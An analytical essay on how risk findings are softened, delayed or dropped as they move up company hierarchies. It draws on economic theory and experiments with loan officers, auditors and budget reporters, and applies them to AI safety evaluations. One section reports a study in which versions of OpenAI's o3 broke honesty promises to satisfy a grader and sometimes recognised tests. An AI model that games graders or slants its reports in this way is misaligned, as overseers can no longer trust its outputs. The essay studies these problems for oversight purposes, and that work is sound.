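A company that rates risks as low, medium or high may therefore lose less information than it seems to. With a gap of 0.05, a form with ten ratings, or one that asks for a percentage, would still convey only three distinct messages. When reporters lean toward release, "low" covers more than half of all cases, including some that the board would consider fairly serious. Crawford and Sobel also found that the board does better as the two sides' preferences converge, if they settle on the most informative set of categories. Nothing guarantees that they will, because if the board ignores every message, reporters have no reason to choose their words carefully.

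Evaluators can usually attach logs and transcripts, so their reports seldom rest on their word alone. The result applies best to expert judgements that come with little evidence a reader could check. In Kartik's model, which connects the two cases, reports are close to the truth when people have very strong reasons not to lie, and become much less informative as those reasons weaken.

### Loan officers and a cut-off that moved

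The best field evidence of shading around a threshold comes from a large European bank. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) analysed 242,011 consumer loan applications handled by 5,634 loan officers between May 2008 and June 2010. Officers entered each customer's details into a computer system that produced a rating from 1 (best) to 24 (worst) and automatically rejected anyone whose rating was worse than a cut-off. Officers could not overrule the system, but they could change the details and ask for a new rating. They earned a bonus of up to 25% of their salary, which depended on how much they lent and on what terms, not on whether customers repaid.

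The bank's official records kept only the last attempt. A little-used risk management system kept every attempt, but officers generally did not know about it. In January 2009 the bank, worried about the economy, tightened the cut-off from 14 to 11 but did not change the officers' sales targets.

| Period | Cut-off | Average attempts when the first rating just passed | Average attempts when it just failed |
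|---|---|---|---|
| May to December 2008 | 14 | 2.09 | 3.23 |
| January 2009 to June 2010 | 11 | 1.93 | 2.76 |

When the cut-off changed, the jump in attempts moved with it. Officers also made fewer attempts than before on most applications that started at 15 or worse, which were now further from passing. This fits the shading rule, in which the cases nearest the threshold are the most tempting to shade.

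Some of these officers may have been correcting typing errors, so the researchers checked which customers later defaulted. Among loans that barely passed the stricter cut-off, 10.1% of those with more than two attempts defaulted within a year, compared with 7.8% of those with one or two. Under the older cut-off, the figures were 12.2% and 7.1%. Among loans that passed by a wider margin, default rates did not differ significantly with the number of attempts. If officers had only been correcting errors, the loans with more attempts should not have defaulted more often.

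One application from May 2009 is hard to explain innocently. A customer with €23,000 of debts asked for €4,000 and received a rating of 12, one notch short of passing. The officer raised the recorded monthly income by €50 and lowered the recorded debts to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer then changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed again. The officer changed them back to €10,000 and booked the loan.

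The bank checked random samples of the paperwork, but this did not stop the practice. Officers no longer made the decision, which was based entirely on numbers, but they still entered those numbers. In the published version of the study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) estimate that the incentives lowered the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points.

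Bank staff also shade their reports to protect their reputations. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, found that loan officers at a commercial bank held back bad news about borrowers when it reflected poorly on their ability. They reported more accurately when they expected a colleague to take over the borrower, since a successor would probably expose the problem anyway. An evaluator who has vouched for a safeguard has a similar reason to keep quiet if it later fails.

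### Status reports and the boss's opinion

Software projects are closer to AI development, though the evidence is less precise. Snow, Keil and Wallace (2007), in *The effects of optimistic and pessimistic biasing on software project status reporting*, examined how project managers slant their reports in both directions. Keil, Smith and colleagues (2014), in *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting*, estimated from the records of 56 experienced managers that 60% of reports were biased, and that the bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic. On those figures, more than 40% of all reports made a project sound better than its manager thought it was.

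*Biased project status reports* (2009), a survey of 91 professionals who worked on government systems, found more bias in projects that were large or important or had too few controls. The launch of a frontier model is both large and important. But people may understate how much they slant their own reports, and neither result can be checked against an outcome such as loan defaults.

A junior auditor's judgement can shift toward a superior's view while the junior is still reading the evidence. Wilks (2002), in *Predecisional distortion of evidence as a consequence of real-time audit review*, asked auditors to judge whether a company was likely to stay in business. Some learned the view of the partner in charge before reading the evidence, and others learned it afterwards. Those who knew it beforehand interpreted individual pieces of evidence as more favourable to the partner's view, and their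 final judgements were also closer to it.

The auditors' own beliefs seem to have shifted, so strictly speaking this is not shading. It may be harder to prevent, because a dislike of lying restrains people who know they are misreporting but not an evaluator who has sincerely come to share an executive's opinion. Wilks also found that auditors expect juniors to agree with their superiors, but do not expect that agreement to increase when juniors learn the superior's view earlier. A manager may therefore mention a hunch before testing begins without realising that it could affect the result.

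Peecher (1996), in *The influence of auditors' justification processes on their decisions*, studied how auditors judge a client's explanation for an unusual change in its accounts. When the client seemed honest, auditors whose reviewer favoured relying on clients found the explanation more plausible than those whose reviewer wanted objectivity or scepticism. When the client seemed less honest, a reviewer who wanted scepticism did not make auditors more doubtful.

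The effect may depend on how much room the task leaves for judgement. Duh, Chang and Chen (2007), in *Accountability, Task Characteristics and Audit Judgments*, gave auditors at a large firm in Taiwan either a loosely structured task, explaining a jump in profit margins, or a more structured one, checking purchase orders against invoices. The auditors gave a judgement before and after being told the manager's attitude. In the loosely structured task, confidence in the client's explanation rose by 7.5 points out of 100 under a trusting manager and fell by 8.5 under a sceptical one. In the more structured task, confidence fell by 7 to 9 points whatever the manager's attitude.

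Each group had only 11 to 16 people. In the loose task, those with the trusting manager happened to start about 11 points less confident than those with the sceptical one, so some of the movement may be groups drifting back toward the average. The final judgements were only about 5 points apart, which could be due to chance. Still, the result is a reason to worry more about an evaluator's overall verdict than about a test with a fixed procedure and a clear pass mark.

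Duh and colleagues also describe a 2001 experiment by Turner, in which auditors with a trusting reviewer examined fewer pieces of evidence. Those who did not know their reviewer's view generally behaved as if the reviewer were sceptical. A safety executive might therefore get more careful testing by withholding their view until the results are in.

### Where an evaluation leaves room

Evaluators at AI companies have several ways to reach a preferred answer without reporting a false number. The simplest is to choose how much effort to put into getting the model to succeed. Suppose a model succeeds on 10% of its attempts at each dangerous task in a test. If the evaluator allows one attempt per task, the model scores about 10%. If the evaluator allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the model scores about 65%. Both figures are accurate, but only the second exceeds a 50% threshold.

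This happened at Anthropic, whose 2024 compliance review found that some tests lacked such techniques. The company said that its internal report on the model's capabilities had disclosed this, that it thought the risk of having seriously underestimated the model was low, and that it had begun to track such gaps systematically. The disclosure is evidence against deliberate shading, at least toward readers of the internal report. The score alone could not have shown whether the omission was deliberate, because leaving out such a technique usually lowers a model's score whether testers were simply rushed or wanted a low result.

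Evaluators also decide which runs count. Suppose a model's score is equally likely to land above or below the threshold on any run. If a team reruns the test only when the score is alarming, meaning above the threshold, and then reports the second score, it will report a score above the threshold 25% of the time instead of 50%. Each repeat may be justified, since tests do break and surprising results deserve a second look. The bias comes from not rechecking reassuring results too. A log of every run, like the bank's hidden archive, would show this bias, but the final report would not.

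Wording matters most when the evidence is thin. "We found no sign that the model can do this" and "we cannot rule out that the model can do this" may describe the same test results. OpenAI, for example, has treated models as over a threshold because it could not rule out that they were. At a company that does this, the second sentence can trigger new safeguards when the first may not. An evaluator who prefers the first sentence can therefore choose it without changing any data.

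Anthropic ran into this difficulty with its threshold for automating AI research. Its February 2026 verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 already rested on subjective assessments, and it said that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to argue that it had dealt with the most pressing risks from misaligned models. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than that one, whether or not the new model crossed the threshold. This promise lowers b in the shading rule, because there is less to gain from a convenient verdict if much of the work is due either way. Paying people for accurate forecasts affects the other side of the rule, by increasing what they lose when they misreport.

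The claim that evaluators at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind shade their reports is only an inference from their incentives and from what people do in banks, software projects and audit firms. No public data measure whether they do. The bank study would be hard to repeat at an AI company because it needed hundreds of thousands of applications, while an AI company tests perhaps a few dozen models a year, often against thresholds with no numerical score. The study also relied on a change in the bank's cut-off, which is easier to reproduce because AI companies change their thresholds too. Anthropic split its threshold for AI research in two in March 2025 and revised its threshold for chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. With complete logs from before and after such a change, a researcher could check whether borderline results, repeat runs and cautious wording moved with the threshold.

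### When an AI model writes the report

Some people on the reporting line may have an AI model do part of the writing, and a model can also learn to give whatever answers score well. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually automated, scores a model's output and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that does what its developers want looks the same as one that does whatever scores well, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

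In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and the safety research group Apollo Research found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy further on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that tempted them to break an explicit promise of honesty in order to finish.

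| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the grader's supposed preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78. On coding tests, later versions also sided with the grader more often on average, though the trend was stronger in some tests than in others. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, the average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 points in the ordinary model and 86 in a version trained to cheat on tests.

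The comparison with human reporters is limited, because these versions of o3 had no safety training and breaking a promise in a coding task is not the same as understating a risk. But the results weaken the case for reading a model's written reasoning as a safeguard. On the researchers' targeted tests, the two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and acted to please it in 39% to 42%. Asking a model outright is not reliable either, since some models recognised the question as a test and gave the answer they expected to score well.

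A company that uses a model to draft risk reports could adapt the experiment by training one copy of the model on documents about a reviewer who likes low estimates and another on documents about a reviewer who likes high ones. It would then give both copies the same test results and compare the risk figures they write.

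## What reviewers gain by passing, softening or stopping a finding

A team lead at an AI company judges the reports that evaluators send up and also writes reports for the executives above. When an alarming result arrives, the lead has to decide whether it is sound and consider how passing it on will affect their own standing. Most budgeting experiments leave this person out and pair one subordinate with one superior, who keeps all the profit and so has every reason to want the truth. A few newer experiments add a manager in the middle, whose interests differ from those of the owner above and the employee below.

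### Five ways to handle a finding

In the invented example, the evaluator reports a 30% risk, the release threshold is 20%, and a launch is worth $10,000 to the team lead. The lead can pass the figure on, soften it, delay it, return it for more evidence or stop it.

| Choice | What happens to the launch | What the lead gives up or risks |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The board holds the model back | The $10,000, and awkward questions from executives |
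| Soften | It goes ahead if the new figure is below 20% | Signing a figure the lead doesn't believe, while the evaluator may still have the original |
| Delay | It goes ahead if the finding arrives after the decision | Very little, since busy people are often late |
| Return for more evidence | It goes ahead if the extra tests outlast the launch date | Some of the evaluator's time and goodwill |
| Stop | It goes ahead | A decision that is very hard to defend if harm follows |

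In the earlier model of shading, moving a 30% estimate to just under 20% costs $5,000 in guilt, effort and risk of discovery. A lead with the same scruples would soften the finding for $10,000 but not for $4,000. For $4,000, that lead might still delay the finding or send it back for more evidence, because neither requires a false statement. People seem to care about that difference. In the experiment by Douthit and Stevens, subordinates took more slack when they proposed a split of the profit than when they had to state a cost. Delays and requests for more evidence are therefore probably more common than falsified figures, though nobody has counted them at an AI company.

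Sending a finding back is also part of a reviewer's job. Some alarming results come from broken tests, and a board that receives every one of them will soon stop reading. Nobody can infer the lead's motives from a single request for more evidence, but a long record of requests would show more, especially if returned findings tended to resurface just after a launch.

Managers sometimes stop bad news altogether. *Middle Meddling*, an article by Ethical Systems, a business ethics group, describes a field study of a company unit that used deceptive practices. Employees in the unit knew about the practices, but their managers tried to keep the news from senior leaders and other units. Those managers were responsible for turning the executives' ambitious goals into daily work, so the news would have reflected badly on them.

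### Judging other people's reports while filing one's own

*Approval authority* is a reviewer's right to accept or reject a subordinate's report. In *The Behavioral Effects of Approval Authority on Budget Reporting*, Abdel-Rahim, Kuang and Lill (2026) studied how this right affects both reviewers and subordinates. Business students played owners, managers and employees in groups of three, with new groups in each of ten rounds. The employee learned what a project would cost, between 2,000 and 4,000 Lira (an experimental currency, at 125 to the dollar), and requested money for it. The project earned 4,000, so a padded request left less for the owner. The manager had a separate project, costing between 4,000 and 6,000, and sent the owner a request for it, which the owner always paid. Employees and managers kept any padding.

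Some managers also had approval authority. They set a ceiling without seeing the employee's request, knowing only whether the employee's cost was in the upper or lower half of the range. If the request exceeded the ceiling, the project did not go ahead, the employee earned only a fixed salary, and the owner earned nothing from that project.

The researchers ran the experiment in a laboratory with 147 students in February 2020, and again in November with 168 students working from home.

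| | Laboratory, no authority | Laboratory, authority | Home, no authority | Home, authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' honesty score | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Managers' honesty score | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.51 |
| Return on employee's project (Lira) | 520 | 370 | 506 | 400 |
| Return on manager's project (Lira) | 468 | 375 | 376 | 490 |

Employees reported more honestly when a manager could reject their requests, presumably because they feared losing the project. The effect on the managers is much less certain, because the fall in the laboratory could easily have been due to chance and the rise at home was of borderline significance (p = 0.065).

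The researchers had expected approval authority to have two opposing effects on managers' honesty. People who have just policed someone else may feel they have earned some leeway, which psychologists call moral licensing, or they may start to think about how padding hurts the owner. Among managers working from home, those with authority were more likely to say they had considered the owner's feelings, and this accounted for part of their greater honesty, although they answered that question after filing their requests. The two experiments took place nine months apart, one before the pandemic began and one after, so the difference between their results may have nothing to do with working from home.

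Honest employees did not make the owner richer. In the laboratory, the return on the employee's project fell by 150 Lira because rejected projects earned nothing. The total return, including the manager's project, fell from 988 to 745, about a quarter. At home, the managers' own honesty made up for the rejected projects, and the total barely changed, going from 882 to 890.

The ceilings also blocked some honest requests. When laboratory managers knew that the cost was in the lower half of the range, they set an average ceiling of 2,718. A quarter of the possible costs in that half were higher, so an employee with a true cost of 2,800 would have lost the project by reporting it. A team lead who refuses to believe any risk estimate above a certain figure will likewise stop accurate warnings as well as exaggerated ones. But unlike a rejected budget request, which stops a project, a rejected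 warning lets the project go ahead.

In both experiments, managers who padded more tended to set slightly tighter ceilings, though the correlations were weak (0.12 and 0.15). Perhaps people assume others behave as they do. If so, a reviewer who shades reports may be quicker to suspect evaluators of exaggerating.

A follow-up survey of 200 American adults suggests that approval authority also affects what managers think their superiors want. Participants imagined being a middle manager. Among those who imagined working in the same building as everyone else, participants with approval authority believed more strongly than those without it that the top manager cared about profits rather than exact budgets (5.7 against 5.0 on a seven-point scale). Approval authority made no clear difference among those who imagined working remotely. An executive who lets a team lead sign off on safety findings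 might therefore do well to explain what the sign-off is for.

### When a report becomes an opening bid

Subordinates may also think differently about a report once somebody can reject it. Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008), in *The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals*, compared requests that stated a project's cost with requests that only proposed how to split the profit. Having to state a cost led subordinates to take less slack when they had the final say, but made no difference when the superior could reject the request. From their answers afterwards, subordinates seemed to have treated the exchange as a negotiation rather than a moral choice. Rankin and colleagues suggested that the superior's power had "crowded out" the subordinates' wish to be honest.

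Douthit and Stevens suspected instead that the 2008 result arose because participants could compare both sides' earnings, which invites people to think about fair shares. When they hid the superior's earnings, honesty had a much larger effect, as the section on slack described. With those earnings visible, as in 2008, the effect was small enough to be due to chance, so the two experiments roughly agree where their conditions were alike.

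In the later experiment, superiors rejected between 22% and 34% of requests, and both sides lost the project's earnings each time. When superiors could also set the subordinate's salary, they were more likely to reject a request of a given size if it stated a cost than if it proposed a split. Some people will apparently give up money to punish a lie, even when they would have accepted an equally greedy request made without one.

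Evaluators seldom know exactly what a launch is worth to their team lead, so their position is closer to the version with hidden earnings, in which honesty persisted. Bargaining could still start if the lead habitually trims risk estimates. Evaluators would then inflate their figures to compensate, and honest ones would lose out, just as honest teams do when an executive cuts every request for time.

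Superiors who can reject a proposal can trade their approval for something they want. In *Public and Private Forms of Opportunism within the Organization* (Schatzberg and Stevens, 2008), 96 MBA students played managers or producers. The producers proposed production budgets and secretly chose how hard to work. Giving managers the power to reject a budget cut slack, or padding in the budget, by about half. Managers who let more slack through expected more effort in return, and on average they got it. This exchange was stronger when the same pairs stayed together, and it raised the managers' expected pay without lowering the producers'.

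These managers bore the loss from the slack themselves, so they had reason to allow it only when the benefit was greater. When a team lead goes easy on a product team in return for its cooperation, the company loses money or someone else is less safe.

### Favours at someone else's expense

The economist Jean Tirole modelled this problem in a 1986 paper on collusion in organisations. An owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker. The supervisor sometimes obtains proof of how productive the worker could be, and can hide that proof but not forge it. If the supervisor hides it, the worker can pass off an easy job as a hard one, and will share the gain with the supervisor in money or favours. Tirole concluded that the owner has to pay the supervisor at least as much for revealing the proof as the worker would offer for hiding it.

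Suppose that only the evaluator and the team lead have seen logs of a safeguard failing, and each gains $10,000 from a launch. The company offers the lead $12,000 for passing on such evidence. If the lead does so, the lead gets $12,000 and the evaluator gets nothing. But if both keep quiet and the evaluator does the lead favours worth $3,000, the lead ends up with $13,000 and the evaluator with $7,000. To prevent such a deal, the company would have to offer more than $20,000, the pair's combined gain from a launch.

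The two parties can't sign a contract for such a deal, so it depends on trust, and many evaluators would refuse it. The argument also assumes evidence that nobody can forge. Logs come fairly close, but an expert's judgement that a model "might" be deceptive does not, and a $20,000 reward for such judgements would attract false alarms.

Favours can begin without an explicit deal. *The Effects of Transparency and Voice on Managerial Decisions and Employee Effort* (Kuang, Li and Yang, 2022) describes an experiment in which a manager divided a fixed sum between an owner and an employee, and earned more when the owner received more. The employee then chose how hard to work, which affected both the manager and the owner. Managers gave employees a larger share, at their own expense, when employees could see the division, and a still larger share when employees could also say beforehand how much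 they wanted. The managers hoped for effort in return, but employees worked less on average when they could see the division, apparently because many thought their share unfair.

The people watching a team lead may want different things. If engineers waiting for a launch can see what the lead decides, the lead may favour a softer report. Evaluators who can see the version that goes to the executives may push the lead to pass the finding on intact.

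*Target Setting in Hierarchies* (Bouwens, Hofmann and Schwaiger, 2024) uses data from an organisation with three layers to study ratcheting, in which a manager sets a harder target after an employee does well. Middle managers under more pressure to perform ratcheted their employees' targets more. Headquarters reduced that pressure when most of a manager's employees had missed their targets in the previous period. The data show an association but don't prove that the pressure caused the ratcheting. If evaluators face the same pattern, a team that finishes an eight-week evaluation in six weeks, under a lead with a launch date to meet, may get six weeks next time and learn not to finish early.

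### Closeness and shared gains

An evaluator can also change a report without any request or favour, to fit what they guess the team lead would like. In *The Behavioral Effects of Social Distance and Residual Claim Distribution*, Kuang, Majerczyk and Yang (2023) tested how such guesses depend on how close a subordinate feels to the manager and how much the manager loses from slack.

In one experiment, 321 students worked in groups of three, each with a subordinate, a manager and an owner. In some groups, the subordinate and the manager sat in the same row and competed as a pair in a puzzle contest for a shared prize. In the others, the manager was paired with the owner and the subordinate competed alone. Subordinates then reported production costs for ten rounds and kept any amount they added to the true cost. The manager and the owner shared the resulting loss in fixed proportions.

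| Manager's share of the loss | Honesty score when distant | Honesty score when close | Probability of so large a gap by chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.39 | 9% |
| 33% | 0.36 | 0.28 | 41% |
| 5% | 0.37 | 0.17 | 3.5% |

Closeness seems to have made subordinates more honest when the manager had a lot to lose (50%) and less honest when the manager had little to lose (5%). This fits their answers afterwards, when subordinates who felt close to the manager reported thinking more about the manager's earnings at 50%. At 5%, they reported thinking less about the manager's opinion of them, perhaps because they assumed a friend who lost almost nothing wouldn't mind.

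Each figure in the table comes from only 16 to 21 subordinates. The managers had no decisions to make, so the experiment measures what subordinates expected of managers, and a real manager might not have met those expectations. In a separate survey, Kuang and colleagues asked 60 people, with an average of 14 years' full-time work experience, about padding a budget in their current job in a way that would hardly affect their supervisor. Those who felt closer to their supervisor thought the supervisor would find the padding more acceptable.

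At AI companies, almost everyone on the reporting line has a residual stake well below 5%, and even an Anthropic co-founder owns only about 1.4%. On this evidence, a friendly relationship between an evaluator and a team lead could make risks more likely to be understated. But percentages may be the wrong measure, because 5% of a student's padding was worth a few cents or a few dimes, while a co-founder's 1.4% of a serious loss is a very large sum. The result also needs replicating. Abdel-Rahim and colleagues gave managers half of the return on the employee's project in some sessions and none in others, and this had no effect on anyone's honesty.

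A lead with shares or a launch bonus gains from an understated risk. Church, Hannan and Kuang (2012), in *Shared interest and honesty in budget reporting*, studied lying that also benefits a colleague. Participants playing managers either kept all their padding or split it equally with an assistant, who had no say. The researchers adjusted the exchange rate so that managers personally gained the same amount from each unit of padding either way. The average honesty score was 0.19 when managers kept all the padding and 0.10 when they shared it.

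Managers who shared seem to have told themselves that they were helping the assistant: 43 of the 44 thought the assistant wanted an inflated budget. But when the researchers let another group of managers choose between an even split and keeping 80%, the managers kept 80% in 78% of their choices, which suggests that the assistant's benefit was more an excuse than a motive.

The excuse that padding helped the assistant was often a poor one as well. In a second experiment, Church and colleagues first asked 45 assistants what they wanted, and 17 wanted no padding. Managers who learned that their assistant wanted an honest budget had an average honesty score of 0.62. Managers who heard nothing behaved much like those whose assistant favoured padding, with average scores of 0.25 and 0.23.

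This suggests an easy step for a team lead, who can tell evaluators before testing starts that an accurate figure matters more than the launch date. Evaluators who hear nothing may assume the launch date matters more. The experiment had only about 15 managers in each group, each making one decision, and the assistants stated their preferences anonymously. Evaluators may discount the same words from a boss who is expected to say them, especially if the boss recently lowered someone's rating for delaying a release.

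### Investigations that find nothing

Auditors have a similar problem when their doubts prove unfounded. Their profession expects them to be sceptical and question evidence that seems inconsistent, even when the extra work takes the job over budget. In 2016, Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart tested whether superiors reward this. As Brazel explains in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, they kept a staff auditor's judgement and actions the same and varied only the result. Superiors rated the auditor higher when the investigation uncovered a misstatement in the accounts than when it found an innocent explanation.

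The penalty applied even when the staff member had kept the superior informed and the superior had approved the extra work, according to *Research Insights: Auditor Professional Skepticism*, a summary by IFAC, the international accountants' federation. Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in a replication, also called *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*. They tried attributing the budget overrun to the sceptical work, but this did not reduce the penalty.

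Marshall, Mullis and colleagues (2020), in *Reexamining the Outcome Effect*, dispute that superiors penalise auditors who investigate and find nothing. These auditors may be rated lower than those who find a misstatement only because superiors reward the discovery. In two experiments with practising auditors, the researchers separated the decision to investigate from its result and from the budget overrun. They found a reward for finding a misstatement and no penalty for finding none, even when the investigation went over budget.

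An evaluator's decision to follow up an odd result can depend on whether they are penalized for finding nothing. Suppose one such result in ten points to a real danger, an investigation costs the company $60,000, and missing a real danger would cost it $5 million. The company should want the investigation, since the expected saving is $500,000. Suppose also that finding a danger is worth $10,000 to the evaluator's career. If finding nothing costs the evaluator $3,000, they lose an average of $1,700 by investigating, whereas without that penalty they gain an average of $1,000.

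Nobody has run this experiment on AI evaluators. They may be more likely than auditors to be penalized, because an investigation just before a release can delay the launch as well as add hours to the budget. Such a penalty would also make returning a finding for more evidence an effective way to get rid of it. If the second round of tests turns up nothing new, the evaluator has taken up more of everyone's time without strengthening the finding.

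Occasional rewards for justified investigations that find nothing may not solve the problem. Shipman (2021), in *Encouraging Skepticism in Auditors*, reports on three experiments in which Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer found that such rewards could make auditors less sceptical on later tasks, even when there were warning signs. The auditors saw the reward as better than they had expected and became cautious about risking it. If surprise is the cause, a company might do better to routinely credit well-reasoned investigations, and to decide on the credit before anyone knows the result.

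### A team lead with a share in the launch

None of the three-level experiments on budget reports let a manager edit a subordinate's report before passing it on, though this is what a reviewer at an AI company can do most easily. The managers with approval authority set a ceiling without seeing the request, and those in the experiment on closeness only waited for their pay. Any estimate of how readily reviewers soften other people's findings is therefore still an inference.

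The participants were mostly students playing for a few dollars, and they could only lose another student some money or harm an imaginary headquarters. A team lead may have years of income at stake. Larger payoffs made little difference in the die-roll studies that Abeler and his co-authors pooled, but even those were far smaller than a share in a successful AI company. More serious harm could make people more honest, since many people who would pad an expense claim would not hide evidence that a product could kill someone. An experimenter can't ethically create that danger, so evidence of its effect will have to come from real companies.

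A team lead who does respond to money still bears little of the harm from a bad launch. Suppose the lead owns 0.001% of a company and a launch adds $1 billion to its value. The lead's shares rise by $10,000, the same gain as before. If the safeguard breaks, the company loses $500 million and outsiders lose $4 billion. At a 30% risk of failure, the expected harm is $1.35 billion, more than the launch is worth, but the lead's shares lose only $1,500 on average.

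Softening the finding also puts the lead's reputation at risk. Suppose that if the safeguard breaks, there is a 10% chance that someone traces the low estimate to the lead, costing the lead's career $50,000. This adds another $1,500 of expected loss. Including the $5,000 cost of misreporting from the earlier model, the lead loses $8,000 and gains $10,000 by softening the finding.

Giving the lead more shares strengthens the incentive to soften the finding. With twice as many, the gain rises to $20,000 but the total cost rises only to $9,500. Even an owner of the whole company who ignored outsiders would want the launch, since it gains $1 billion against an expected loss of $150 million. Making the edit easier to trace weakens the incentive. If the chance of tracing it to the lead rises from 10% to 50%, the expected damage to the lead's career rises from $1,500 to $7,500. Softening then costs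 $14,000, which exceeds the $10,000 gain from the original shareholding, so a lead with that shareholding does better to pass the finding on.

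## How small distortions add up across layers

When a reviewer softens a finding a little, the next reviewer starts from the softened figure. The reviewer who softened it may see little harm in doing so, because the figure still looks serious and anyone above can ask for details. In the invented example, the evaluator, the team lead and the executives each report a figure before the board sees one, so a 30% risk can shrink or disappear at three layers.

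### Lost warnings and shrinking figures

Suppose each layer passes on a warning four times out of five. The chance that it reaches the board is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

or about half, although each layer taken alone looks fairly reliable.

| Chance that each layer passes a warning | After 1 layer | After 3 layers | After 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% |
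| 80% | 80% | 51% | 33% |

These losses also make silence less reassuring. Suppose the board believes that evaluators find a serious problem in one launch out of ten. If every warning got through, silence would mean that evaluators had found no serious problem. If three layers each pass on 80% of the warnings they receive, silence should lower the board's estimate only from 10% to about 5%.

Shading adds up in the same way. If each layer lowers the figure it receives by a fifth, the evaluator reports a 30% belief as 24%, the team lead reports 19.2%, and the executives report 15.4%. The board releases the model because that figure is below the 20% release threshold, though nobody lowered it by more than 6 percentage points.

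Shading also costs less when several people share it. In the earlier model, an evaluator who believed the risk was 35% reported it honestly, because moving it below 20% cost more than the launch was worth. But if three people each take off about 5 points, the cost to each is only about $1,250. They can do this without conspiring, as long as each expects the others to trim a little too. The saving depends on each person comparing the new figure with the one they received. A team lead who knows what the evaluator originally believed may feel responsible for the full gap between that belief and the new figure.

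### When the board can correct the figure

A board that knows each layer lowers the risk estimate by a fifth can divide 15.4% by 0.512 to recover the original 30%. Or it could leave the figures unadjusted and hold back any model with a reported risk of 10.2% or more.

The board is in a much worse position if each layer may cut the figure it receives by anything from zero to two-fifths. A report of 15.4% could then be the evaluator's true figure, or what remains of a true figure of 71%. The average shading is the same as before, but the board has lost most of the information in the report. The board therefore loses more information when it doesn't know the reviewers' incentives than when it does, even if the known incentives are bad.

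The extremes occur only if all three layers behave alike. The true figure is below 20% only if the layers together lowered it by less than about 23%. If each layer is equally likely to lower the figure by any rate from 0 to 40%, this happens about 4% of the time when the layers vary independently and about 21% of the time when all three use the same rate. People who share a launch date are likely to lower the figure by similar amounts, so an AI company's board is probably closer to the second case.

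Omission is harder to undo. If a board receives ten warnings in a year and knows that half get lost, it can infer that there were about twenty, but it can't tell what the missing ten were about.

### What economic theory predicts

The economist Oliver Williamson used the same kind of multiplication to explain why companies don't grow without limit. In the model of Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, each level of a company achieves only a fraction, α, of what the level above wants. With n levels, the fraction that survives from top to bottom is

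αⁿ⁻¹

If each manager supervises five people and α is 0.8, a new bottom level has five times as many workers as the level above it but only four times the useful output. At some point, adding another level costs more than it brings in.

Later researchers disagreed about how firm this limit is. Calvo and a colleague showed that loss of control may limit a company's size if employees know when someone is monitoring them, but not if they can't tell. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) let the quality of communication change over time and conjectured that every hierarchy eventually becomes uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. They support this with a simulation, so the result depends heavily on how they assumed communication decays.

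Williamson's α is a fixed rate of loss. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) instead assumes that everyone in the chain reports strategically to influence the final decision. It extends Crawford and Sobel's model, in which a single reporter conveys only rough categories, to a chain of reporters. When nobody in the chain randomises, intermediaries can't improve on direct communication, and their order makes no difference. A supplementary appendix shows that making an intermediary more biased in the direction they already lean can only shrink the set of possible outcomes.

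In the earlier case of three categories, the evaluator's ideal level of caution is 0.05 below the board's, and the board responds to "low", "medium" and "high" with caution of about 0.27, 0.70 and 0.93. A team lead who sees only the word "high" will change it to "medium" only if 0.70 suits the lead better than 0.93 for a typical case in that category. This requires a lean toward release of about 0.12, more than twice the evaluator's. A lead with a lean of 0.1 would pass every label on unchanged, but one with a lean of 0.2 would relabel every "high", so at most two categories could reach the board.

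On this theory, ten mildly biased layers may lose no more information than one does, while a single strongly biased layer can cause most of the loss. Williamson's model instead predicts a steady loss as layers are added. The two probably differ because Crawford and Sobel's reporters and readers know one another's preferences and allow for them. Losses at each layer seem more likely when people have to guess at each other's motives, as they often do in a real company.

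Ambrus and colleagues also found that their results for intermediaries break down when people in the chain randomise. An intermediary can then improve communication, and one way is to lean in the opposite direction from the evaluator. Suppose the evaluator's ideal is 0.25 below the board's, a gap so wide that direct communication conveys nothing. Now add a reviewer whose ideal is 0.15 *above* the board's. The following arrangement is stable, in that nobody gains by departing from it:

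- The evaluator reports "high" when the true state is above 0.8 and "low" otherwise.
- The reviewer passes on every "high" but changes one "low" in six to "high".
- The board responds to "low" with caution of 0.4 and to "high" with 0.7.

If "high" meant only the worst fifth of cases, the board would respond with a caution level of 0.9. That is far more than the evaluator wants, so the evaluator would stop using the word. Because the reviewer occasionally raises false alarms, the board responds less cautiously to "high", and the evaluator becomes willing to use it when things are bad. The board's average loss is then about 24% lower than if it heard nothing. A reviewer who leans toward release can't achieve this with the same two messages. The reviewer must also raise false alarms at exactly the right rate, so this result is a reason to want some cautious people in the chain rather than a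 procedure anyone could follow.

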